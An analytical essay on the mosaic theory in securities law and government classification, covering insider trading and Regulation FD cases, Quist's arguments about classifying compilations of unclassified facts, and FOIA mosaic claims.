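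Jurors could have believed everything Rajaratnam's lawyer, Dowd, said about Galleon's research and still convicted Rajaratnam of securities fraud, because Judge Holwell had told them it was enough if inside information was "a factor, however small" in the decision to buy or sell. On appeal, Rajaratnam argued that this instruction let the jury convict him without finding that a tip had caused a trade. The Second Circuit replied that, under its precedents, a trader need only have known that he possessed the information, so the instruction had, if anything, favoured Rajaratnam.

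He also failed to have the recordings thrown out. One of his complaints was about an FBI affidavit that paraphrased an earlier conversation about the chipmaker Xilinx. Roomy Khan, a former employee who was by then helping the FBI, had asked whether he got his view from someone at the company. The affidavit gave his answer as "yes, somebody who knows". He had actually said "Yeah I mean, somebody who knows his stuff", which could also describe a good analyst. Holwell agreed that the real answer was more equivocal, but he and the appeals judges thought the rest of the affidavit justified the wiretap.

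The tapes also helped convict Rajat Gupta, one of Rajaratnam's sources. In October 2008, Rajaratnam told a colleague that a Goldman Sachs director had told him the bank would lose $2 a share, when the market expected it to earn $2.50. The law firm Wiggin and Dana recounts that Galleon traded in Goldman's shares the day after Rajaratnam spoke to Gupta, who had just attended a Goldman board meeting. In *United States v. Gupta* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the trial judge was right to let the jury hear such calls.

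The Galleon verdict did not make it illegal to combine trivial facts. Some commentators said it was the end of the mosaic defence, but the law firm Sidley disagreed in *The Raj Rajaratnam Conviction* (2011) and was right about the law. Sidley argued that the result owed a lot to facts that most insider trading cases lack. Prosecutors rarely have, for example, a defendant on tape discussing unpublished earnings.

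### Buying access to experts

Investigators next turned to expert networks, firms that recruit people with specialised knowledge, such as doctors and engineers, and charge hedge funds and other investors to talk to them. Much of what these experts share is general knowledge, such as why hospital doctors prefer one drug to another or why a new chip is hard to make. The danger comes when a client asks for operational details that the expert also knows, such as how many chips a named customer ordered this month.

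One such expert was Sidney Gilman, a neurologist who helped oversee the safety of a trial of an Alzheimer's drug. Through an expert network, he became a paid consultant to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital. In July 2008, Gilman gave Martoma the trial's disappointing results before the two companies behind the drug announced them. SAC sold its shares in both companies and bet against them. Prosecutors put its profits and avoided losses at about $275 million, and a jury convicted Martoma in 2014. The trial results were material on their own, however much else he had learned about Alzheimer's disease from doctors.

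Expert networks also made the personal benefit required by *Dirks* easier to prove, because the insider often received a consulting fee. Some people in the business did not even pretend to offer expertise. *Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'*, a 2014 article by the law student Davidowitz, cites John Kinnucan, whose firm Broadband Research advised investors on technology companies. Kinnucan pleaded guilty in 2012 and admitted getting private information from companies' employees so that clients could trade before the companies announced it.

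By then, traders were citing the mosaic theory to reassure one another. According to the government, as reported by Courthouse News, the portfolio manager Samir Barai wrote to an alleged co-conspirator in November 2008 that nobody would have enough evidence against them, and gave as his reason that they all used "mosaic theory". Barai's three co-defendants had all pleaded guilty by the time the Galleon jury was deliberating. The fund manager Doug Whitman made a similar argument at trial in 2012, saying that he had traded in Google, Marvell and Polycom on the basis of his own analysis. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to two years in prison.

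### Adjectives and numbers under Regulation FD

In these criminal cases, the disputed piece of information was usually a number or news of a deal. Regulation FD has produced harder cases because company officials tend to choose their words carefully when they speak to analysts.

In April 2003 Kenneth Goldman, the finance director of the software company Siebel Systems, attended a private meeting with one investor and a dinner with several more. According to the SEC, he told them that the company's activity levels were good or better and that its pipeline of possible sales was growing. The share price rose about 8 per cent the next day. The SEC sued under Regulation FD, arguing that he had been more optimistic in private than the company had been in public. In *SEC v. Siebel Systems* (2005), a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, finding that Goldman's remarks conveyed the same information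 as the company's public statements. He wrote that the SEC had scrutinised individual words, down to the tenses of verbs, but that Regulation FD did not require officials to repeat public statements word for word. He feared that such close parsing would discourage them from talking to investors at all.

*SEC v. AT&T* (2022) concerned unpublished figures on AT&T's phone sales. Early in 2016, the company's customers were buying fewer new smartphones than expected, and it was heading for its third consecutive quarter of revenue below analysts' forecasts. Three investor relations executives telephoned analysts at about twenty firms, one at a time, and the SEC alleged that they disclosed the figures. The analysts cut their forecasts until the average was just below the revenue that AT&T then reported.

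AT&T replied that it had already told the public that customers were keeping their phones longer. It also argued that investors cared little about revenue from phones, on which it made almost no profit. In September 2022 the judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, although he thought the SEC's evidence was strong. That December AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, then the largest penalty in a Regulation FD case, and the three executives agreed to pay $25,000 each. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

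The share price moved in Siebel's case, so investors may well have learned something from Goldman's manner or emphasis. But a judge can't easily measure the difference between "good" and "better". The evidence was clearer in AT&T's case, because each analyst had a forecast before the call and a lower one after it. Company officials therefore have more freedom to describe the business in general terms than to help an analyst correct a figure.

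Two studies suggest that Regulation FD reduced selective disclosure without removing the advantage of a private meeting. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) compared how far share prices moved when analysts published forecasts and recommendations before and after the regulation took effect, and found that the average movement fell by 28 per cent. Technology shares were collapsing in the same months, which makes any before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. But the drop in price movement varied with features of the broker and the company that Gintschel and Markov associated with earlier selective disclosure, which supports their view that some analysts had been passing on what companies told them.

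*What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses one listed company's records of its managers' private meetings with investors. Investors who had met the managers made better-informed trades in the company's shares, and the advantage was concentrated among hedge funds. These investors may have heard something improper or been good at completing a mosaic. Skilled investors may also ask for more meetings. Records from a single company cannot settle the question, but they do show why investors value private meetings even though managers are not supposed to tell them anything important.

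### Secrets about another company

An insider might also use his employer's secret to trade another company's shares, which lawyers call shadow trading. Matthew Panuwat looked for possible acquisitions for Medivation, a cancer drug company that in 2016 was itself for sale. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) sets out what he did on 18 August. At 12:19 p.m. the chief executive emailed Panuwat and twelve colleagues that Pfizer really wanted the company and hoped to complete a deal that weekend. The email named a price. Seven minutes later Panuwat began buying options that would pay off if shares in Incyte, another cancer drug company, rose. He spent $116,905, and his purchases made up at least 70 per cent of the day's trading at each of the three strike prices he chose.

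Pfizer announced the purchase on the following Monday. Incyte's shares closed 7.7 per cent higher, and the SEC put Panuwat's profit at $107,066.

Panuwat argued that news about Medivation was not material to Incyte, because the two companies made different drugs for different diseases. The judge thought a jury could disagree. Medivation's own finance director had named Incyte as one of very few cancer drug companies of similar size left, and analysts had written in reports that a purchase of Medivation could make Incyte more attractive to buyers. Panuwat pointed out that analysts had also written in one of those reports that Incyte's shares had not yet benefited from the takeover talk.

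The analysts' reports were public, Medivation had announced in July that it was talking to several possible buyers, and the financial press had reported a mid-August deadline. An outsider who put this together and bought Incyte options on 18 August would have broken no law, even if he had guessed that Pfizer would win. Panuwat had the skill to draw the same conclusion, but he had also received the email.

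The SEC still had to show that Panuwat breached a duty, and he owed none to Incyte. The SEC argued that he had misused information entrusted to him by his employer, Medivation. The law firm Proskauer describes three sources for that duty: Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the common law. After an eight-day trial, described in the SEC's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024), the jury took little more than two hours to find him liable. In September 2024 the judge denied him a new trial and fined him about $321,000, three times his profit. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, the judge also rejected the idea that the SEC had to prove Panuwat knew Medivation prohibited the trades.

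The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. His employer's policy barred trading in "another publicly traded company", including competitors, customers, partners and suppliers. Panuwat says this list is complete and omits Incyte, while the trial judge took the word "including" to introduce examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while Judge Jacqueline Nguyen seemed more doubtful of the defence. VanDyke also asked whether an employer's written policy should prevail over a general duty not to exploit entrusted information. Akin Gump thought the most Panuwat could expect was a new trial. In August, the hearing was still the latest entry in Law360's running list of news about the case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. If the Ninth Circuit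 upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

### Data bought from a supplier

Investors also build mosaics from datasets they buy, such as card payments, satellite images or app downloads. App Annie sold estimates of how mobile apps were performing. Companies gave it confidential figures on their own apps in return for free analysis, and it promised to use them only in aggregated and anonymous form. In September 2021 the SEC alleged that between 2014 and 2018 the company had used the raw figures to adjust its estimates, which made them more accurate and more valuable to trading firms. The SEC also alleged that App Annie had assured those firms it had consent for the way it used the data. The SEC charged App Annie and its former chief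 executive, Bertrand Schmitt, with fraud, and they settled for more than $10 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC brought no charge against the trading firms in that case.

Trading on a dataset can be lawful even when the data is both material and nonpublic. A fund that buys photographs of Harrowby's car park, and sees it emptying week by week, has not stolen the information or deceived anyone. The fund would risk liability if it knew that a guard was selling the images from the company's own security cameras. Legality therefore depends on the source of the information as well as its content. If nobody breached a duty by providing it, the analyst does not need the mosaic theory under the SEC's general fraud rule, although the CFA Institute's stricter standard may still prohibit the trade. If someone did breach a duty, the theory protects the analyst only if that piece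 of information is immaterial. The theory therefore matters most when analysts talk to people inside companies, who usually have a duty of confidentiality but also know many immaterial facts.

### Whether analysts should stop questioning insiders

Davidowitz thinks that analysts should give up those conversations. He argues that an analyst will nearly always meet the conditions in *Dirks*. Almost every employee of a listed company signs a confidentiality agreement, so an employee who tells an analyst anything useful is breaching a duty, and the analyst should know it. The agreement also makes the information nonpublic. Judges count a better reputation or a closer friendship as a personal benefit. He considers the last condition, materiality, so vague that almost any fact could qualify. He cites the convictions of Rajaratnam, Gupta and Whitman as proof that juries no longer accept the argument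 that a piece of information was too minor to matter.

The first part of this argument is useful. An analyst who telephones a junior employee can't assume that she is free to talk, and his only defence may be that what she told him was trivial. But Davidowitz's examples do not support his conclusion about materiality. The Galleon tapes were full of earnings forecasts and takeovers, which were material by any standard, so they do not show that a jury would convict an analyst for learning about a caterer's contract. Davidowitz concedes that analysts may still, "technically", collect immaterial facts from insiders and combine them.

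The Second Circuit also made the personal benefit harder to prove in *United States v. Newman* (2014). It overturned the convictions of two fund managers, partly because prosecutors had not shown that the managers knew what the original insiders gained. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected part of that decision and confirmed that a gift of information to a trading relative is enough to show a personal benefit, but it did not change the requirement of knowledge.

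Davidowitz proposes that companies tighten their confidentiality agreements and that analysts rely only on investor relations officers, whose job is to speak to them. He expects analysts to object that they need to check what those officers say. The Equity Funding case supports that objection, because an analyst who followed Davidowitz's advice in 1973 would have heard only the company's denials. Official channels are not always safe either, since the AT&T executives who telephoned analysts worked in investor relations.

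The broader reply is that other investors benefit from analysts' questions, because the answers make share prices more accurate. Mudd (2002), in *The Missing Piece of the Mosaic*, adds that analysts check companies' claims, which is especially valuable for small companies that many investors would otherwise overlook or distrust. Mudd had the opposite worry to Davidowitz, fearing that company officials who were unsure which facts were material would stop giving analysts even harmless ones. She wanted the SEC to add a bright-line definition of materiality to Regulation FD.

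Mudd has the stronger argument about the value of research, but it applies only when analysts do research. A trader who gets the quarterly figures from a friend a few days before they are published may also move the price closer to its true value, but he has done no research and profits at the expense of the investors who trade with him. The mosaic theory is easiest to defend when most of what an analyst knows comes from his own work.

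### When ordinary investors can combine facts too

Until recently, only a professional had the time to do that work. An investor with a few hundred dollars in Harrowby would not have read an Ohio planning board's minutes. She can now use an AI research tool to compare the company's filings, job advertisements and local records, and to identify what looks unusual. This affects the mosaic theory because judges have assumed that a reasonable investor sees less in a small fact than an analyst does.

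If judges came to expect a reasonable investor to use such tools, some private hints would become less important. A remark from Harrowby's finance director about the expiring lease would add little if anyone could already use the tools to get a well-supported forecast that the Ohio plant will close.

Other remarks would become more important. The caterer's six-month contract means nothing to an investor who knows only that the company makes castings, but it could be decisive for one whose tool has already found the other signs. An official who mentioned the contract privately might then be disclosing something material. In *Elkind*, a tool that searched Liggett's old press releases could have shown anyone that Liggett's preliminary earnings statement was unusual, making it harder to call that insight Peter Barry's own.

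Judges could avoid this result by continuing to assume an investor who reads the news but does no research. Company officials could then still discuss small facts freely, and analysts would keep their advantage, though it would depend less on skill and more on access to the finance director. This choice is awkward because the SEC has justified the mosaic theory by analysts' skill and persistence.

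AI tools also make it harder to know where a conclusion came from. Suppose a bank gives all its staff the same research assistant, which can search both published filings and the confidential files of clients planning a merger. A trader asks which drug companies look cheap, and the answer draws on a client's file without mentioning it. Unlike Rajaratnam, who knew that he was getting tips, this trader may know only that the tool recommended a share. The rule that a trader must have been aware of the inside information was not written for such a case. The bank could keep the confidential files out of the traders' version of the tool. Otherwise it would need to record which documents each answer drew on, because neither the trader nor an investigator could work that out from the recommendation.

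## Deciding whether a collection of unclassified facts is secret

The Army engineer's table about Harrowby Castings has five rows, each of them unclassified. An official has to decide whether they are secret together.

Obama put the compilation rule in a single sentence of his 2009 order. An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" and two conditions hold:

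1. The association or relationship meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.
2. None of the separate items already reveals it.

The first condition applies the damage test. In Harrowby's case, the official might say that a foreign government could time a crisis for the months when the Army cannot replace the missiles it fires. The second condition limits the rule to secrets that no single item reveals. If one row read "plant closes in June", the secret would be in that row, and the official should classify the row.

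The order remains in force. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), named it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual for officials who classify military information, explains the rule with the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of the parts. It tells officials not to classify a collection merely because it holds a lot of information in one place, unless they can describe the damage. The Navy had come close to treating quantity as the problem in July 2008, when the Chief of Naval Operations told classifiers to consider compilations when they updated their guides, "due to the large volume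 of data" on Navy networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instruction, said it covered dozens of guides, on subjects from undersea warfare to intelligence cover and deception. The Federation warned that the policy is open to misuse because it requires even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

The Defense Department also gives its officials a rough scale of damage, which the order lacks. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could leave the department unable to perform one or more primary functions, Secret if disclosure could stop a significant proportion of those functions, and Top Secret if the losses could be catastrophic. On this scale, a few months without missile housings might rate only Confidential, unless the Army relied on that missile for much of its air defence.

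### Who decides, and what they write on the page

The engineer should start with the missile's classification guide. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the regulations that implement the order, a person who marks a compilation as classified is normally applying a decision that an official with original authority has already made. If the compilation reveals something new, an official with authority over the subject must make a new decision.

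The Department of Defense tells officials who write classification guides to identify dangerous combinations of unclassified facts in advance and list them. It also tells them to check whether another official has already classified the same combination, and to give each entry one definite level, never a range such as "Unclassified to Secret". Each classified entry must briefly explain why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure would do, and how someone can refer to the subject without revealing the secret. An official in a hurry can issue the decision as a memorandum, but must add it to a guide within a year.

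Suppose the guide has no entry for the closure of a supplier, and the official who receives the table decides that it is Secret. The page would then carry these markings:

- SECRET at the top and bottom
- (U), for unclassified, in front of every row
- the official's name and position
- "Reason: 1.4(g)", which refers to the order's category for vulnerabilities and capabilities
- a date or event for declassification
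- an instruction explaining when the rows form a classified compilation and when they do not

The Information Security Oversight Office requires a page to be marked Secret when the facts on it are secret in combination, even if every line is unclassified on its own. The reason line gives only a category. The official who classifies the page need not write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to do so if someone later challenges the decision or demands access. Someone who relies on a classification guide names the guide instead of copying the reason, so a reader has to consult the guide to learn why the information is secret.

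The instruction matters most when someone copies individual rows from the page. The official might write that each row is unclassified alone, but that the lease date and the haulier's monthly contract are Secret when they appear with the name of the missile. A clerk could then quote the lease date in an ordinary letter, but the letter would not carry the instruction, so its recipient would have no warning about the other rows. If a second clerk put the haulier's contract and the missile's name in another ordinary letter, both clerks would have followed the instruction, but the two letters together would disclose the Secret combination.

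Databases make labelling even harder because each search can combine a different set of records. If a system cannot determine the right marking for a result, the result gets the highest level of anything in the database by default. The page must also carry a warning that some of its contents may belong at a lower level and that nobody may use the page as a source for marking other documents.

Anyone with authorised access to the table who thinks the official was wrong may challenge the decision in writing. The agency has 60 days to respond or to say when it will. After 120 days without a response, the challenger may appeal to a panel of senior officials and experts, whose decisions only the President can overturn. In August 2026, according to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Most of these appeals probably have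 nothing to do with compilations, but with a backlog this long, the panel would not decide whether a plant's closure was secret until long after the plant had closed.

### Compilations and associations

In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist argued that officials should not classify a mere collection of unclassified items. Quist was a classification officer for the contractor that ran an Energy Department nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The presidential order of the time let officials consider information "in the context of other information", and experts disagreed about whether that phrase covered compilations.

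Quist thought much of the disagreement came from using one word for two things. He distinguished a compilation, which is an orderly arrangement of existing material gathered from many sources into one document, from an association, which is a sensitive link between one item and another. The Department of Defense gives the example of ordinary frequency-control circuits. Anyone can buy them, and officials cannot classify them, but the fact that a particular weapon contains one may reveal something secret about the weapon. Quist did not object to classifying associations, which officials had done for decades.

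Quist also separated compilations that a clerk could make from those that need an expert. A clerk can copy the owners of every plot in a township from public records onto a map, work out the road distances between a state's cities, or list the titles of all the reports written for an agency in a year. The result is useful because it is convenient, but everything in it was already in the sources. An expert who compiles a technical handbook selects the reliable figures, and a scientist who writes a review article comments on what others have found. Both add what Quist called substantive value.

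If an expert has added something, the official should examine the addition. It may be secret in itself, become secret only when a reader connects it with the older material, or make the older material secret. Quist pointed out that officials already judge every document this way, so they need no special rule for compilations. He concluded that if nobody has added anything and every item is unclassified, the collection should be unclassified too.

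Whether the Harrowby table can be classified depends on where one draws these lines. If its heading is "Harrowby Castings, Ohio plant", it contains five facts about a company. If the heading is "Sole source of missile housings", the engineer has added an association between the plant and the weapon, and Quist would let an official classify that. She also used her judgement to pick, out of thousands of facts about a factory, the five that point to a closure, which no clerk would have done without being told what to look for. By Quist's definition she added substantive value, so his rule against classifying compilations would not apply to her table.

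The same is true of most collections that would worry an official. Quist's prohibition then covers only mechanical lists, such as every title or every address. Obama's rule, written eighteen years later, applies only to compilations that reveal an additional "association or relationship". An official who followed that wording would classify few collections that Quist would have left unclassified.

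### The keystone principle

Quist based his main argument on what he called the keystone principle of classification. The Energy Department forbade its officials to divide classified nuclear information so that every part, including its context, was unclassified. Quist compared this to cutting up a secret photograph. At least one important piece must stay secret, or anyone could collect the pieces and reassemble the photograph.

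It follows that if a collection of unclassified facts reveals a secret, officials made a mistake in clearing one of the facts. The remedy is to correct the classification guide and classify that fact. Classifying the collection does not help, because the individual facts are still in circulation.

Quist applied this to lists of Defense Department research projects. Officials had sometimes classified a list of unclassified project titles because the titles together showed trends in secret research. He argued that if the trends should be protected, some of the titles should be too. Otherwise an adversary could collect the titles and see the trends.

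The principle works only if officials can foresee what a clever reader will infer from each fact. Quist therefore told them to assume that anyone who receives an item is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information already released. This test is far stricter than the reasonable investor standard in securities law. A classification officer must withhold a fact if the best-informed reader could combine it with released information to work out a secret.

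With AI tools, many more people come close to matching Quist's imaginary reader than did in 1991, and the Department of Defense now asks the people who write its guides to consider whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Officials who make Quist's assumption are less likely to be surprised, but if they apply it strictly, they may find a reason to classify almost anything.

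Sometimes, as with the public facts about Harrowby, officials also have no piece left to classify. Quist accepted this. He wrote that the government should not pay to protect information that an adversary can easily get without spying, and that people will stop taking classification seriously if officials apply it to things that obviously cannot be kept secret.

Quist added a weaker argument from the executive order in force when he wrote, which, like Obama's, covered only government information. He reasoned that the government does not control unclassified items in the way it controls secrets. But the order also counted information that the government produced, such as a table that an Army engineer makes at work, no matter who controls the facts in it.

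### Trade secrets, copyright and hard work

Quist looked for support in trade secret law and copyright law. A manufacturer cannot claim a trade secret in a set of well-known workshop methods unless the combination is unique. Copyright protects a compilation if its author selected or arranged the material in an original way, but it never protects the facts. In both cases the compiler has to contribute something beyond the parts, and Quist thought classification should follow the same principle.

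Quist also used this comparison to answer the objection that a list should be classified if it took enough work to compile. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain by known methods, simply to make the adversary spend the time and money. Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that counted fifteen person-years as substantial effort, and a list could take that long to compile. He replied that producing scientific data takes expertise, while compiling a list takes only patience. He also noted that most American courts refused to accept hard work alone as grounds for copyright in a compilation.

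The commercial cases support his argument less than he suggests. A court he quotes held that a trade secret can consist of parts that are each in the public domain, if the combination is unique and gives a competitive advantage. A supporter of the compilation rule could say much the same about military secrets. Judges have a reason to ignore labour in copyright cases, since otherwise the first person to collect some facts could stop others from using the collection. That reason has no bearing on damage to national security. A list can save a foreign intelligence service fifteen years of work, whether clerks or physicists would have done it.

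The exception for effort matters much less now for a different reason, because compiling the facts takes far less work. A clerk who once spent months copying entries from public registers can now have a program do it in an afternoon. An adversary can do the same, so a government that classifies its own copy of the list gains little time.

### Ten small risks and one benefit

Quist also argued from arithmetic. Suppose releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does none, because otherwise officials would have classified it. By this reasoning, the damage from releasing any number of unclassified items adds up to zero, so a collection of them needs no protection.

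Whether this works depends on what zero means. A coded message reveals nothing to someone without the key, and the key reveals nothing without the message. Each does zero damage alone, but together they give away the contents. Quist could answer that an official who assumes an expert reader would never release the key once the message was public. In symbols, let D(A) be the damage an adversary could do with a set of items A, and let A be everything already released. An official may release a new item x only if

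D(A + x) − D(A) = 0.

If every release passes this test, the total damage stays at zero, and Quist is right. If officials check only that D(x) = 0 for each item alone, the total can be any amount. The stricter test can still fail when two offices work at the same time. One might clear the message on the day another clears the key, each correctly believing that the other item is still secret.

In a footnote, Quist conceded another exception. Officials might release an item that carries some risk because its benefits outweigh that risk. The risks of several such items may then add up, while their benefits are the same benefit counted several times. Quist gave no numbers, but suppose that ten monthly progress reports on a new aircraft each carry a risk of 1, and that publishing any of them would reassure taxpayers that the aircraft is on schedule, a benefit worth 5. Each report would qualify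 for release on its own, but publishing all ten would carry a total risk of 10 for the same benefit of 5.

| What the official considers | Risk | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report alone | 1 | 5 | Release |
| Ten reports, counting the benefit ten times | 10 | 50 | Release |
| Ten reports, counting the benefit once | 10 | 5 | Withhold |

Each of the ten reports would pass review on its own, but releasing all ten would do more harm than good. The best decision is to release one and withhold nine, because each report after the first adds risk and no benefit. To decide this, an official has to know whether a colleague has already released one. Releasing four reports would still do more good than harm, and releasing five would do equal amounts of each. An official who saw only the sixth could not tell from its contents that releasing it would make the total harm exceed the total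 benefit.

Quist thought his other arguments still held despite this exception. The keystone principle needs some adjustment, however, because no single report is the key piece here, and any nine of the ten could be the ones to withhold.

The exception probably describes ordinary practice better than the rule does. Officials are supposed to leave doubtful items unclassified, so an unclassified item may still carry a small risk that nobody could describe well enough to justify classifying it. These risks can add up when many such items are collected.

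### Adding Confidential items together

Quist also asked whether a collection of classified items can need a higher classification than any item in it. Under the accepted rule, a document takes the level of its most sensitive item, so a thousand Confidential items still make a Confidential document. Quist considered a scale on which releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. On this scale, releasing a hundred different Confidential items would do as much damage as releasing one Secret item, so officials should classify the collection as Secret. Likewise, a hundred Secret items would make a Top Secret collection.

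The items would have to differ in substance. A hundred passwords to the same computer system count for little more than one, because an intruder needs only one.

Quist thought this rule sound in theory. He admitted that nobody can measure damage precisely, but officials already have to estimate it whenever they choose a classification level. Policymakers could choose whether a Secret item should count for 100 times as much as a Confidential one, or only 10 times.

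He rejected the rule because of how it would affect the people who handle secrets. At the Energy Department, an employee with an "L" clearance could see Confidential nuclear information if she needed it for her work, but only someone with a "Q" clearance could see Secret nuclear information. An L-cleared employee could borrow a report containing 60 Confidential items, and later another containing 50 different ones. Each report has fewer than 100 items and is properly marked Confidential. But she has now seen 110 items, so under the additive rule she knows something Secret, although nobody has shown her a Secret document.

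Quist wondered whether the security office would have to request a higher clearance for her or punish whoever had given her Secret information. The librarian who lent her the second report had followed the marking on its cover. To prevent the breach, he would have needed a record of everything she had read, including which items appeared in both reports. The hundredth item she read might also be no more interesting than the first. Quist expected such cases to come up continually and advised against the rule.

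In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme before the Energy Department existed, told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of Secret documents if someone could combine them to calculate Top Secret information. Quist cited this as improper classification, because the individual documents remained Secret. The rule makes more sense as physical security, since a thief who breaks into the filing room gets all the documents at once. But it doesn't stop an employee from reading them one at a time and combining what they contain.

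Department of Defense officials may classify a collection at a higher level than its parts when the combination reveals something new. For example, two Confidential facts could together be Secret if one explains the other. Unlike Quist's scale, this test does not depend on the number of items, so a thousand unrelated Confidential facts would still be Confidential.

### How many missile silos make a secret

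The hardest case for any of these rules is one E. Smith described in 1982 in the journal of the National Classification Management Society. The location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are classified. How should 23 locations be classified, or 498, or 499? Quist mentioned these questions in a reference note but did not answer them.

The keystone principle is only part of the answer. If officials will confirm any location to anyone who asks about that silo alone, 500 people with one question each can obtain the whole list, so some locations must stay secret. But officials cannot use the principle to determine how many, and no silo is more of a key piece than any other.

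In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission dealt with a similar problem in production and shipping records. A single record showed an insignificant quantity of material, but a large number of records revealed a significant total. The Commission told its classifiers to keep enough individual records at the higher level that nobody could assemble enough of the rest to reveal the total. For the silos, this would mean choosing perhaps 50 whose locations could be public and classifying the other 450. The choice is arbitrary, but it gives each silo a fixed status, so a clerk answering a question does not need to know who has asked before.

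It also means giving up the rule that any one location is open, and that rule may have been the point of the policy. People who live near a silo know where it is, and a local official may need to mention it in a planning document. A policy that treats each location as harmless but all of them together as secret limits how many a person may collect, and officials can enforce that limit only by keeping count of how many each person has.

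The compilation rule gives a different answer, because it depends on what a particular set reveals. If 23 silos happen to be all those run from one control post, a list of them shows an enemy how the force is organised, and an official could classify it. A list of 23 silos scattered over several states might reveal nothing beyond their locations. A list of 499 of the 500 silos would be almost as useful as the full list to an enemy planning to attack them all, but the full list also shows that there are no more to find. In guidance that Quist quotes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, treated compilations of unclassified information as generally unclassified, but allowed that the fact that a compilation is complete may be classified.

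### The case for classifying the whole

The Defense Department never accepted Quist's conclusion. It agreed in its 1982 regulation that a collection of unclassified items should normally be unclassified, but it made an exception for unusual cases where the combination provides an "added factor". Supporters of the exception argued that a collection can reveal something that no reader of the separate items would have noticed. Quist replied that their examples were either associations, which need no special rule, or mistakes in the guide.

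Quist suspected that the department needed the exception because its officials judged and marked each paragraph of a document separately. They might discover only at the end that the document as a whole gave something away, and then call it a compilation to repair the error. The Energy Department did not mark individual paragraphs in documents containing Restricted Data, its category for nuclear weapons information, partly because a paragraph's sensitivity depends on the paragraphs around it. Quist admitted that his explanation was oversimplified.

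In 1956 the Secretary of Defense set up a committee on classified information, made up of Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, as chairman and four retired senior officers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The committee cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an example of the Defense Department attempting the impossible by trying to keep secret what it could no longer withhold. Quist thought this especially telling because the committee's members had spent their careers handling secrets.

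But Quist's remedy can produce more secrecy than the practice he criticised. An official who is not allowed to classify a list of project titles will have to classify some of the titles, and everyone who uses those titles will then need a clearance. The compilation rule lets engineers, suppliers and clerks go on using the individual items openly. The Army followed Quist's logic, perhaps unintentionally, after a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all its major combat units. It changed its regulations to make even a single unit's rating Confidential.

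Whether to classify a key piece or the collection depends on who controls the pieces and how many people need them. If the government controls the key piece and few people need it, classifying that piece, rather than the collection, protects the secret. If thousands of people need the pieces every day, it may be more practical to leave them unclassified and classify the few documents that combine them, though an adversary who collects the pieces will still learn the secret.

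When the pieces are already public, as at Harrowby, a Secret stamp cannot keep a foreign government from making the same table, but it can hide the fact that the Army made one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance allowed officials to classify the fact that compiled information represents an official evaluation, and the engineer's table is close to being one. The Army's page would confirm an analyst's guess that a plant will close, because it shows that the people who buy the missile believe the same thing and have no other supplier. As AI tools make the guess easier for outsiders to produce, this confirmation becomes the main thing the stamp can still keep from them.

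## Testing an agency's claim that harmless records add up to a secret

A reporter in Ohio hears that the Harrowby plant may close. She files a FOIA request with the Army for two years of delivery records showing when missile housings arrived and how many came each time. The records have never been classified, but the Army refuses to release them, saying an adversary could combine them with other information and learn something damaging.

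If she sues, a judge will have to decide whether that mosaic argument justifies withholding the records. FOIA has no exemption for mosaics, so the Army must fit the argument into one of the nine exemptions it does have. The Army would probably classify the records now and rely on the first, which covers classified records. The CIA can also use the third, which covers information that another statute protects. Law enforcement agencies use the seventh, which covers, among other things, records whose release could interfere with a case or help people evade the law.

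### What the agency must prove

In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question a classification decision if officials had followed proper procedures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition*, Congress responded the next year by amending FOIA so that judges would decide such cases afresh and could read the classified documents in private.

The burden of proof is on the agency, which usually tries to meet it with sworn statements from officials and an index of the withheld documents. Judge Jia Cobb set out the usual test in a ruling reproduced in LAW.co's *Secret v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2026). The agency can win without a trial if its officials explain their reasons in reasonably specific detail, the information logically falls within the exemption, and no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith undermines their statements. Judges presume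 that officials act in good faith. But the agency must also show that it foresees harm from the release, and hand over any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

The standard is lower for law enforcement techniques. Cobb quoted an earlier ruling that an agency only has to show "the chance of a reasonably expected risk" that someone will get around the law.

A requester who argues that the information is already public has a harder task, because she must point to specific published information that duplicates what the agency is withholding. If the record is classified, the earlier disclosure must also have been official. The CIA was therefore able to withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala, although former CIA officials and others had already written about its involvement in the 1954 coup there.

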